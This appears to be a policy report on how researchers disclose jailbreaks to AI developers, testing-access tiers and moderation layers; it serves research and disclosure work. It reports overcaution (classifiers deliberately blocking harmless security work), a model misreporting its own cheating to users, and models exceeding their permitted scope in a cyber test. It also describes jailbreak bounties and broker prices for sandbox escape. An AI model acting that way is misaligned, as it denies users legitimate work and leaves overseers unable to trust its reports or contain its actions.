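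Google doesn't reward jailbreaks, a policy it explained in 2024 and 2025, and points people to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. A separate form lets users report content that is illegal in their country, though Google warns that filling it in doesn't guarantee action. Both tools are designed for reporting one bad answer and have nowhere to explain a universal jailbreak, a method that produces thousands of bad answers.

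SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, splits its reports in a similar way. According to the security contact file on its website, it offers $250 to $20,000 for security flaws and sends jailbreaks to a separate email address for its safety team. It sends prompt injections there too, although Google and OpenAI both pay for harmful ones. The file gives no response time for either channel, and it expired in June 2026. It also limits the damages a bounty hunter could recover from the company to $200.

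Meta leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme as well, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

A finder who needs to reach several developers can also go through CERT/CC. One of its notices concerns a jailbreak that worked, with identical wording, on services from eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, the maker of Grok, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports the finder's claim that the same prompts later worked on Claude again, so not every developer's fix seems to have held.

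Some finders may prefer to sell to a broker, which buys reports of flaws in other companies' products. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, from a bounty programme connected with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, listed these prices in mid-2026:

- $15,000 for extracting a model's learned parameters
- $5,000 for planting harmful or misleading content in the data a model uses or produces
- $2,500 for escaping the sandbox in which a model runs code
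- $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak
- $100 for getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, though 0DIN marks this category as not applicable to every model on its list

0DIN covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and X, among others, and has a catch-all entry for models it doesn't name. It doesn't buy every jailbreak; for Claude and Grok models, for instance, it rejects jailbreaks that only produce information about illegal drugs.

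The broker's top price for a jailbreak is a fiftieth of what OpenAI offers for one in biology, so the broker is a poor choice for someone with a universal biology jailbreak and a good CV. It is more attractive to someone whose jailbreak has nothing to do with biology, or who has jailbroken a Google or SpaceXAI model, since those companies pay nothing for jailbreaks. Before selling, a finder should ask when the broker will tell the developers and what the finder may publish afterwards.

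The table sets out the developers' own routes for jailbreaks.

| Channel | Jailbreaks it takes | Who can report | Top reward | Terms on telling others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal, biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | NDA; consent needed even after a fix |
| Anthropic open form | Universal, biology | Anyone | None stated | None stated |
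| Anthropic cyber programme | Cyber, Fable 5 only | Anyone | Unpaid | Free to tell other developers; publication once timing is agreed |
| Google in-product feedback | Individual bad responses | Any user | Unpaid | None stated |
| SpaceXAI safety email | Any | Anyone | None stated | None stated |

### One jailbreak that works on five developers' models

Suppose a researcher working alone finds a prompt that gets models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Mistral to give detailed answers to dangerous biology questions. She wants all five companies to block it, and she also wants to be paid and eventually to write about it.

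She has not signed anything yet. She can fill in Anthropic's form and email SpaceXAI's safety team. For Mistral, she can ask CERT/CC to pass the report on, and CERT/CC could also contact the other four. Google is harder to report to, because a thumbs-down can't explain her method. She may need to know someone who works there, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have often had to rely on personal contacts to get a finding noticed. OpenAI is even harder to report to without signing anything. Its safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, so she would have to hope for a case-by-case exception or apply to the biology programme.

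Suppose OpenAI accepts her into that programme. If its terms match those of the GPT-5.5 round, the NDA covers all her findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it legally ambiguous whether she can still warn Google, and it's especially unclear for something she discovered before she joined. She would be wise to get OpenAI's answer in writing before submitting anything.

Anthropic's rules leave it unclear whether participants in its biology bounty may report a jailbreak to other AI companies. The bounty's NDA forbids them to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without consent. In its general disclosure policy, Anthropic asks people whose finding affects several AI companies to report it to each one separately, and promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other services. But that policy excludes adversarial testing of models from its scope, so the promise may not cover jailbreaks.

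Warning all five companies through open channels before applying for the bounties is safest for the public, but it could cost her up to $85,000. Anthropic pays only for new jailbreaks and might not regard one she had already reported for free as new. OpenAI's earlier terms reserved the full prize for the first success. If either company blocks her prompt while considering her application, she will have nothing left to submit. She therefore has a financial incentive to sign first and warn Google, SpaceXAI and Mistral afterwards, if she still can.

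OpenAI could itself pass the jailbreak on to other developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the arrangement. Until they do, the researcher who found the jailbreak cannot easily tell whether her finding has reached anyone else.

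The agreements a researcher has signed determine when she can publish a prompt that works on five models. Anthropic's NDA requires the company's consent even after it has fixed the problem, and OpenAI's NDA also has no stated end date. If she signed neither, no bounty agreement stops her, but the prompt may still work on some of the models, so releasing it in full is not safe until the slowest developer has fixed the problem. She could describe the problem in general terms sooner, as CERT/CC did in its notice about eight companies.

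If her prompt had produced hacking help instead, and one of the five models were Fable 5, Anthropic's cyber programme would have accepted the jailbreak. She would have had explicit permission to tell the other four companies and a way to publish, but Anthropic would not have paid her. OpenAI's biology bounty would not have helped her. Her rights would have been very different because of the subject of the questions, even if the jailbreak were equally powerful.

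### What the critics object to

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks to developers, argued in August 2026 that most developers have no official way to receive such reports. They said that existing programmes usually require an NDA with no end date, and that the developer grades the findings itself.

The argument about NDAs is the most convincing because anyone can check their wording. An ordinary embargo lasts a few months, and the finder can still talk privately to other affected companies. An NDA without an end date removes both the deadline and the freedom to warn others. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

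The terms may also put off the people developers most want to attract. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, most of the reaction on the technology forum Hacker News was critical, and one commenter who was interested in the work thought the NDA was too much to ask. A few forum comments can't show how many capable people stayed away, and only the companies know who applied.

The two authors see a conflict of interest in how developers grade findings. Developers like to announce that their models have withstood outside testing, and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim, so they have a motive to understate how severe findings are. Even FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, has had mixed experiences. Companies listen to it, but they dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. This account doesn't establish who was right in those disputes.

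They also suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, since a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. This is a plausible guess about motives, but an overworked safety team would produce the same silence.

Their claim that someone outside the bounty programs has nowhere to report a dangerous biology jailbreak is close to the truth for OpenAI and Google, but it goes too far for Anthropic, which has an open form and email addresses. These may be poor channels, since Anthropic doesn't promise a reply to jailbreak reports and gives the people who send them no clear legal protection.

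Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs that cover only the prompts and the harmful answers, and that let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask companies to publish their grading rubrics, offer an appeal to an independent expert and keep programmes open all year. OpenAI's biology programme had already become year-round in July. In the longer run, the pair would like an independent clearinghouse to handle the reports.

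The forum post is mainly about payment and its conditions. When it was written, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post gives July 2025 as the programme's start date, but OpenAI announced the public launch in March 2026. The difference matters because six rewards would be very few for nearly a year, but less remarkable for a new programme's first three months.

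The post's best guess is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, with low awareness of the programme and deliberate stinginess as other possibilities. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it has accepted and rejected, or why. Publishing real examples of both, as the post requests, would be an easy improvement and would save researchers from working for weeks on something the company was never going to accept.

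Another complaint in the post is about the rule that a flaw must work at least half the time. A malicious email that hijacks an assistant on one attempt in ten falls well short of that threshold, but an attacker who got 1,000 assistants to read it would hijack about 100 of them, which is a serious attack.

The rule does make reports easier to check, since rare failures are hard to reproduce. OpenAI's detailed rules, which the post quotes, are also less strict than its announcement. They allow for attacks that only work sometimes if the impact is high, but the researcher must prove that the result wasn't a fluke. OpenAI could instead ask for a record of, say, 200 attempts and judge the success rate together with the harm.

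The post proposes also accepting some flaws that have been reproduced only once, because a terrorist group needs only one success. That argument is stronger for jailbreaks, which this bounty excludes, than for hijacked agents.

Some payments are higher. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a challenge in which four teams shared $55,000 for getting past all eight levels. But 339 people took part, so the average was about $162 each, and most earned nothing. A researcher who needs a reliable income would do better to look for ordinary security bugs, especially since OpenAI's November increase, which more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws.

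### The case for secrecy and narrow scope

Developers have good reasons to be careful with a working jailbreak, because if a researcher posts one on social media, anyone can use it until the company blocks it. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking.

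Secrecy may be useful even after a fix. When Peng and colleagues trained a filter on examples of known jailbreaks, altered versions sometimes still got through. A published jailbreak that no longer works could therefore give an attacker a starting point for one that does. This is probably the best argument for Anthropic's rule about resolved jailbreaks. It also applies to general descriptions that reveal which approach to try.

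Test questions need protection because a list of the biology questions that worry a developer most could help someone plan an attack. It would also let people prepare prompts that pass the test without being universal, so the company would pay for jailbreaks that reveal little about its safeguards. A detailed grading rubric raises the same concern, but less strongly. Publishing the general criteria, as Anthropic has done for cyber jailbreaks, carries much less risk.

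Both sides agree that working prompts should stay secret, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let an NDA cover them. They disagree about what a finder may tell other developers, governments and, in general terms, the public. The developers' reasons for restricting disclosure are weakest when a finder wants to tell another developer. Google's safety team, for example, would not use a jailbreak to make a weapon, and the jailbreak keeps working on Google's models while nobody tells the team about it. A finder could also report how long a fix took without helping attackers.

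The argument for a narrow scope is that it saves staff time. OpenAI wants reports that lead to specific fixes. If it paid for every report of a rude answer, its staff would have to read an enormous number of submissions to find the few that mattered. AI tools have made this problem worse, and Anthropic now reserves the right to close AI-written reports if the flaws they describe turn out to be false or theoretical.

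That is a fair reason to decline reports of mildly offensive output, but it is much less persuasive for universal jailbreaks that help with hacking, which are rare and serious. OpenAI still has no dedicated channel for reporting them. Its biology programme has shown that it can set a high threshold and handle the reports that meet it. It could do the same in other areas, or accept serious reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for Fable 5.

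### Why the policy survey ranks the companies differently

Piao and colleagues put Google and Meta among the nine vendors that do most to explain which AI flaws they want reported, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave list both among the companies that exclude jailbreaks. The two assessments are compatible because Piao and colleagues' survey looked at how clearly a company's policy deals with AI flaws of any kind. Google's policy is very clear, and it explicitly excludes jailbreaks.

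The survey placed OpenAI in a lower group, with vendors that kept AI issues out of their reward programmes, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave name it as one of only two developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. The difference is partly due to timing, because the survey's history of policy changes ends in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its public safety bounty.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 grades, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, rank the companies in yet another order. For risk assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The institute looked at bounties and disclosure, but the grade covers risk assessment more broadly. Google tied with two companies that, unlike it, pay for jailbreaks, which suggests that such payments have little effect on the grade.

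The survey is the better guide to reporting a prompt injection that leaks data, and Google is a good company to report one to. The critics' concerns matter more for a universal jailbreak, and anyone reporting one should read the NDA before sending anything.

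## Access tiers: who may test which model

A researcher can test only the version of a model that its developer lets her use, and the largest developers now offer several versions. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, with different safeguards. OpenAI offers its most permissive hacking model only to organisations that have passed two rounds of approval. Government testers may get a model weeks before the public does, along with details of its safeguards that ordinary users never see.

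### Seven levels of access

How much of the system a tester can see partly determines what she can learn. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, she sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets her inspect the whole model and retrain it. Safeguards also affect what she can learn, because a filter that blocks a request hides what the model would have done with it.

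| Level | Who can get it | Cost | Safeguards | What a tester can see or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Almost anyone | Free, or a subscription | All | Her own prompts and the answers |
| Ordinary API (a connection for programs) | Anyone who sets up billing | A fee per token | All | The same, plus standing instructions and automated tests |
| Enterprise terms | Organisations with a contract | Contract or usage fees | All, unless the organisation also has verified access | Staff permissions and, for some, data storage |
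| Verified cyber access | Security professionals who pass checks | Usual fees | Fewer cyber safeguards | Behaviour that cyber safeguards normally block |
| Researcher grants | Applicants the developer picks | Developer pays some or all | Often the public ones | Depends on the grant |
| Pre-release testing | Evaluators the developer invites | By arrangement | Sometimes reduced | Sometimes the safety monitor's reasoning |
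| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Free download, own computing | Only those the user keeps | Everything, including retraining |

Cost is a small obstacle to simple tests. At launch, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic. Running a prompt 150 times, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output each time, would have cost about $9. Testing an agent costs far more because a single attempt can take hundreds of steps.

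Enterprise terms mostly change how the developer handles data. Anthropic normally keeps 30 days of traffic on its most capable models for safety monitoring, so it has a copy of a researcher's successful jailbreak even if she doesn't report it. For companies that can't accept this retention, it has announced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*).

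A grant may pay for testing without giving testers a better view of the model, as Anthropic's biology bounty does. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a larger fund, with $35 million in credits. Most of the fund's stated purposes concern finding and patching flaws in open-source software, so someone who wants to test Claude itself is not an obvious candidate.

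Downloading a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, gives researchers the deepest access. They can look inside the model, retrain it and keep testing the same version for years. However, a flaw in a downloadable model may not exist in the products most people use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice between testing systems with millions of users, which researchers would prefer, and having the depth of access that rigorous work needs, which companies rarely allow to those systems.

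### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies that were partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. The two are the same underlying model at the same price, so the difference for customers was whether they were cleared to use Mythos 5.

Classifiers in Fable 5 flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead, and the user gets a notice. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cyber ones.

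Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable at some point in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. An accountant may never see the notice that this has happened, but the average is little use to a security researcher, whose work consists largely of the requests the classifiers look for. She also has to watch for the notice while testing, because answers from Opus 4.8 don't show how Fable behaves.

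The same arrangement applies to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. It describes the customers as vetted organisations, although the rules of Anthropic's verification programme also let individuals apply.

### Verified access for security work

Software defenders often need the kind of help that AI safeguards block. For example, a defender may have to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, to find out whether the flaw is dangerous. An attacker would ask for the same thing in the same words, so AI developers have responded by checking who is asking.

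OpenAI introduced *Trusted Access for Cyber* in February 2026, with an invitation-only route for researchers who needed more permissive models. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it created two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as developing exploits.

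OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced security work. GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading general model at the time, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through the Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. Blue made little difference because it removed the filters around the model, but the model's training still led it to refuse. The test contained only the most sensitive requests, so it probably understates how much Blue helps with everyday work such as analysing malware.

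Anthropic reorganised its programme in October. The table compares the current tiers, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak help page.

| Tier | Can individuals apply? | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Yes | Mythos 5.2 and other recent models, with safeguards eased for defensive work |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | No | The same models for authorised attacks and exploit development, for up to 75 people |
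| Anthropic Specialized Access | No | The same models for testing critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Yes | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | No | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Freelance researchers can get better access at Anthropic than at OpenAI. They can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and the company aims to answer within two days. Those it accepts get the newest Mythos model. At OpenAI, they can normally get only the Blue tier, which keeps GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards in place. OpenAI's August announcement described both tiers as open to approved individuals, so its policy has since become stricter.

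An individual would need an organisation's backing for offensive work. A small testing firm applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access without a recognised accreditation must show at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates and evidence of recent work for a client. A firm with a recent CVE credit is exempt from these requirements. This favours people who find conventional bugs, because jailbreaks seldom get CVE numbers. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. It reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government and sets no target time for deciding them.

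These programmes exist mainly to let people test software with a model, rather than test the model itself. OpenAI restricts Daybreak users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test, so a researcher who wants to attack OpenAI's safeguards would be wise to get permission through a bounty first. Anthropic's programme is a little more helpful because it permits independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure.

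Neither company's cyber programme changes the biology safeguards. Each company has a separate programme for life scientists, so a researcher studying the same jailbreak in both cyber and biology could need two approvals from each company.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

Companies can also launch a model in stages. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 but initially gave it only to about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that the US government had asked for the limited preview and that OpenAI had told the government who was taking part. Press accounts said the government also approved the partners individually. TechSpot found the criteria for approval unclear.

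The White House cleared a wider release of the model on 8 July and the public got access the next day, according to disclose.io's disclosure policy newsletter, *Policy Pulse* (2026). Four private testing organisations had been working with the model since 3 June, five weeks before the launch. Researchers without an invitation had to wait for the public release.

OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it, saying that government control of access should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. The company also staged its next major release, GPT-6 Astra, this time because of its own concern about misuse. It judged that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. An incident in July, in which models OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging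 Face, had heightened that concern. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Astra went first to vetted Daybreak participants, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to frustrated users. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

European officials have noticed how much access to AI models depends on decisions made in Washington and San Francisco. On 7 July the European Commission promised a plan for "structured access" to advanced AI for cybersecurity, including its own secure testing platform.

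### What privileged testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides the best public example of what deep access can yield. For its tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI let it read the reasoning of the model that monitors for harmful content, see the exact wording of the safety policy, and learn immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, and often developed them in hours. Some worked through long tasks such as finding software flaws and building exploits, and they did not seem to make the model less capable.

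OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before the launch, but UK AISI expected that more testing would find similar ones. OpenAI's other tests gave a more reassuring picture. The company reported that it had dealt with everything the four private organisations found. Its own automated search, which used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, found a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI's fixes then reduced that jailbreak's success rate to 0%.

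Real attackers cannot read the monitor's reasoning, and nobody has published a comparison of equally skilled testers working with and without it, so it doesn't follow that a criminal could do the same in an afternoon. Ordinary researchers can't read the reasoning either and have to guess why a prompt failed, which slows them down and leaves the developer with fewer outside reports.

A year earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). At first CAISI thought attackers couldn't exploit them. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had used early access to learn how the product was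 built, but it did the later testing on the released version.

In the same period, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on its biology safeguards. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, built special configurations for them, and met them about once a week. Those conditions probably helped the testing as much as the technical access did, since a tester who can ask an engineer about an odd result wastes less time.

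Even testers with privileged access cannot always complete their evaluations. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 in six hours, but a configuration problem prevented it from checking how well OpenAI's final fix worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

### How a tester's tier affects her report

A tester's level of access affects what she can discover. UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with impossible targets to see whether it would cheat. The model sometimes described its own strategy as cheating in its private reasoning, then played this down or left it out of its message to the user. UK AISI could see this because OpenAI had given it the full reasoning. Someone with only the final message might have accepted the result as legitimate and had nothing to report.

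A tester's access tier also affects whether a behaviour counts as a flaw. An exploit from Fable 5 is a jailbreak if the model's classifiers should have blocked it, but Mythos 5 is providing the service the customer paid for when it writes the same exploit for an approved tester. The tester has to explain in the vulnerability report which safeguards applied, or the reader can't tell whether anything went wrong.

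The developer then has to reproduce the finding. Daybreak's reduced refusals are off by default, so a triager who repeats a prompt without switching them on may see only a refusal. The model's name may not be enough to identify the version tested. In August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant a new version in ChatGPT but the July version in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). A finder should record the product, the date, the tier and any notice that another model had answered. OpenAI's staff can presumably recreate those conditions, but a coordinator such as CERT/CC or a researcher checking the claim independently might not be able to.

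A researcher may lose access while she waits for a fix. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw verified access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI apologised for an error that disrupted some people's access to Daybreak Blue and told those affected to apply again, without promising to let them back in. In June, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough to obey new US export controls. A researcher who loses access can still send her report, but she can't add evidence or find out whether the fix works.

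Deeper access may also limit what an evaluator can say. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the ways companies protect themselves when they grant it. An evaluator bound by one can publish less of what she finds than an ordinary user can, even though she knows more. UK AISI's GPT-5.6 findings did become public, but in a summary that OpenAI wrote for the document it published with the model.

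### Security and independent scrutiny

The case for restricting some abilities is strong. A model that can break into well-protected systems would help criminals as well as defenders, and a filter that checks only the request often can't tell the two groups apart. Checking identity adds information that the request lacks. A staged release also gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool.

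Deep access carries risks even with skilled and honest testers. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber test with live internet access and the models' cyber classifiers switched off. Models went outside the permitted scope 19 times, and two of those events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. The others involved another company's models. UK AISI has since tightened the security of its tests. Giving the same setup to anyone who asks would be reckless, since even a specialised government institute had this problem.

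But restricted tiers protect the public only as far as the safeguards on the public version hold. UK AISI's results for GPT-5.6 are worrying because anyone who finds a universal jailbreak gains some of the capabilities meant for the restricted tier. Fable 5's safeguards looked stronger at launch. An outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, though UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial. In both cases, developers need people to keep attacking the public safeguards, and most of those people will have no special access.

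Developers also choose who evaluates their models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies help decide which security firms get the strongest tools. In research, evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to embarrass it. There is no direct evidence here that this has changed anyone's findings. UK AISI's findings were unflattering, though a small research group would have more to lose than UK AISI.

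Time also limits testing. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. They propose matching access to the stakes. Black-box testing might be enough for a minor update, a large jump in ability would call for grey-box access and substantial information, and white-box access would suit cases where the release decision depends on the result. They think companies can manage most of the added risk with controlled interfaces, audit trails and temporary accounts. These safeguards take staff time, which companies are short of just before a launch.

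Some of what researchers need is much less dangerous than an unfiltered model. A stable version to test against and a clear statement of which safeguard blocked a request would both help them reproduce flaws without giving anyone new hacking abilities. Identifying the safeguard is riskier, because attackers could use that information to improve their prompts, but a developer could share it with vetted researchers while leaving every safeguard in place. The current cyber programmes don't offer this information, but remove safeguards for approved users. Removing safeguards makes sense for defending software but does little for people who test the safeguards.

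### What has changed since 2024

Longpre and colleagues described a much less formal system in March 2024. Admission to a researcher programme seemed to depend partly on knowing someone at the company. Applicants without connections might never hear back, and the chance of a reply to a reported flaw varied greatly between developers. When a closed product refused a request, researchers struggled to tell whether a filter, the model or the user interface had blocked it. These observations came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they are good evidence of what researchers experienced but not of how common each problem was.

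The procedure for applying for access is clearer now, at least for security work. Anthropic publishes what applicants must provide and how long it expects a decision to take, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Individuals can get reduced safeguards on some very capable models. Government institutes receive a depth of access that Longpre and colleagues said proprietary systems rarely provided.

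Connections may still help applicants gain access. OpenAI considers, among other things, a Daybreak applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a well-known security company can demonstrate far more easily than a graduate student. The new tiers also serve only certain subjects. A researcher who studies whether a chatbot gives some patients worse medical advice than others gains nothing from reduced cyber safeguards, and still has to work with the public product and guess which part of it produced the answer.

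## Moderation systems and account enforcement during testing

When a commercial model doesn't answer a researcher's prompt, she can't always tell why, and the reason affects what the result means for a flaw report. The developer may have trained the model to decline, a safeguard classifier may have blocked the request, or the developer may have restricted her account because of her earlier prompts.

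### The layers a prompt passes through

Suppose a researcher asks a model to write an exploit for a bug in a small program she maintains, to find out how serious the bug is. A classifier may check the request before the model answers. On Claude Fable models, these checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Text she never typed can therefore trigger a block. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse because of its training. If it starts to answer, a classifier can stop it.

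The developer may then pass the request to a weaker model, whose answer would help an attacker less. Later, the developer may review the account's activity for patterns of misuse and warn the user or suspend the account. Anthropic uses several layers because none of them is reliable alone.

OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of failure that approved security users may still encounter. In a model-level refusal, the model replies but declines to help. In a system-level intervention, separate software blocks, slows or reroutes the request. Only a model-level refusal is evidence of how the model behaves.

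### What users see in the app and through the API

When a request to Fable is blocked, Anthropic's apps automatically switch to an Opus model by default, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a block pauses the conversation instead. Neither model answers attempts to extract the model's private reasoning.

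API customers have to set up the switch to Opus themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the code 200, which normally means success, and a separate field gives the reason it stopped. A test script that checks only for error codes could therefore record a block as a very short answer. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows developers how to detect these blocks.

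In June 2026, OpenAI described an extra automated check for GPT-5.6 that could delay an answer, after which the user saw either the answer or a message that the content couldn't be shown. Users could choose to retry with a faster, weaker model, but the check did not switch them silently. If a user's account had made many requests that looked risky, OpenAI might temporarily check everything the user sent to its two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including questions unrelated to security or biology.

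| | Anthropic's Fable models | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the apps | Opus usually answers, with a notice | An extra check delays the answer or withholds it |
| Through the API | The request stops, with a reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback | The answer may take longer while the check runs |
| How to contest a block | Feedback tools in the apps, an appeal form for API requests | Thumbs-down, or a message to Support |

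OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers had previously also rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. Notices about the rerouting appeared first in a test version of one program and later in the others, so some users would have had to check the API logs to learn which model had answered. OpenAI said it planned to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, but the GPT-5.6 checks show that it still used some account-level measures.

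### Fable 5's cyber classifiers

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system) and bug bounty work. Professionals do these things every day, but Anthropic aims to block them too.
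- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging or fixing a known flaw. Any blocks here are mistakes.

Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests by setting its classifiers to trigger unless a request looks clearly safe. It calls the harmless requests caught this way a "safety margin". The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, since someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may only reach harmless material. Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

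The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's launch figure, fewer than 5% of sessions interrupted, includes justified blocks and so isn't a false-alarm rate. The figure could also be low even if one profession were heavily disrupted. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions belonged to security researchers and the classifiers interrupted all 20, that would add only two percentage points to the average.

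Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after a suspension of nearly three weeks, with an additional classifier aimed at a technique that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique over 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It gave no figure for that increase. The 99% figure covers only this known technique, not how well the classifier would block a new one.

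Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports an outside test in which the relaunched model solved 54.8% of the tasks in a software engineering benchmark on the first attempt, roughly 10 percentage points less than in June. Opus 4.8, which took over the blocked prompts, scored 45.3%. Scores on Mercor's professional-services tasks hardly changed, which supports its view that the new classifier caused the drop.

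Those scores allow a rough estimate of how many more tasks the classifier disrupted. If every disrupted task failed, disrupting about 15% of the tasks would explain the drop. If Opus took over the disrupted tasks and succeeded at its usual rate, the classifier would have had to disrupt about half of all the tasks. Benchmark tasks aren't typical sessions, and some of the difference may be chance, but the effect on serious coding work was probably much larger than "under 5% of sessions" suggests.

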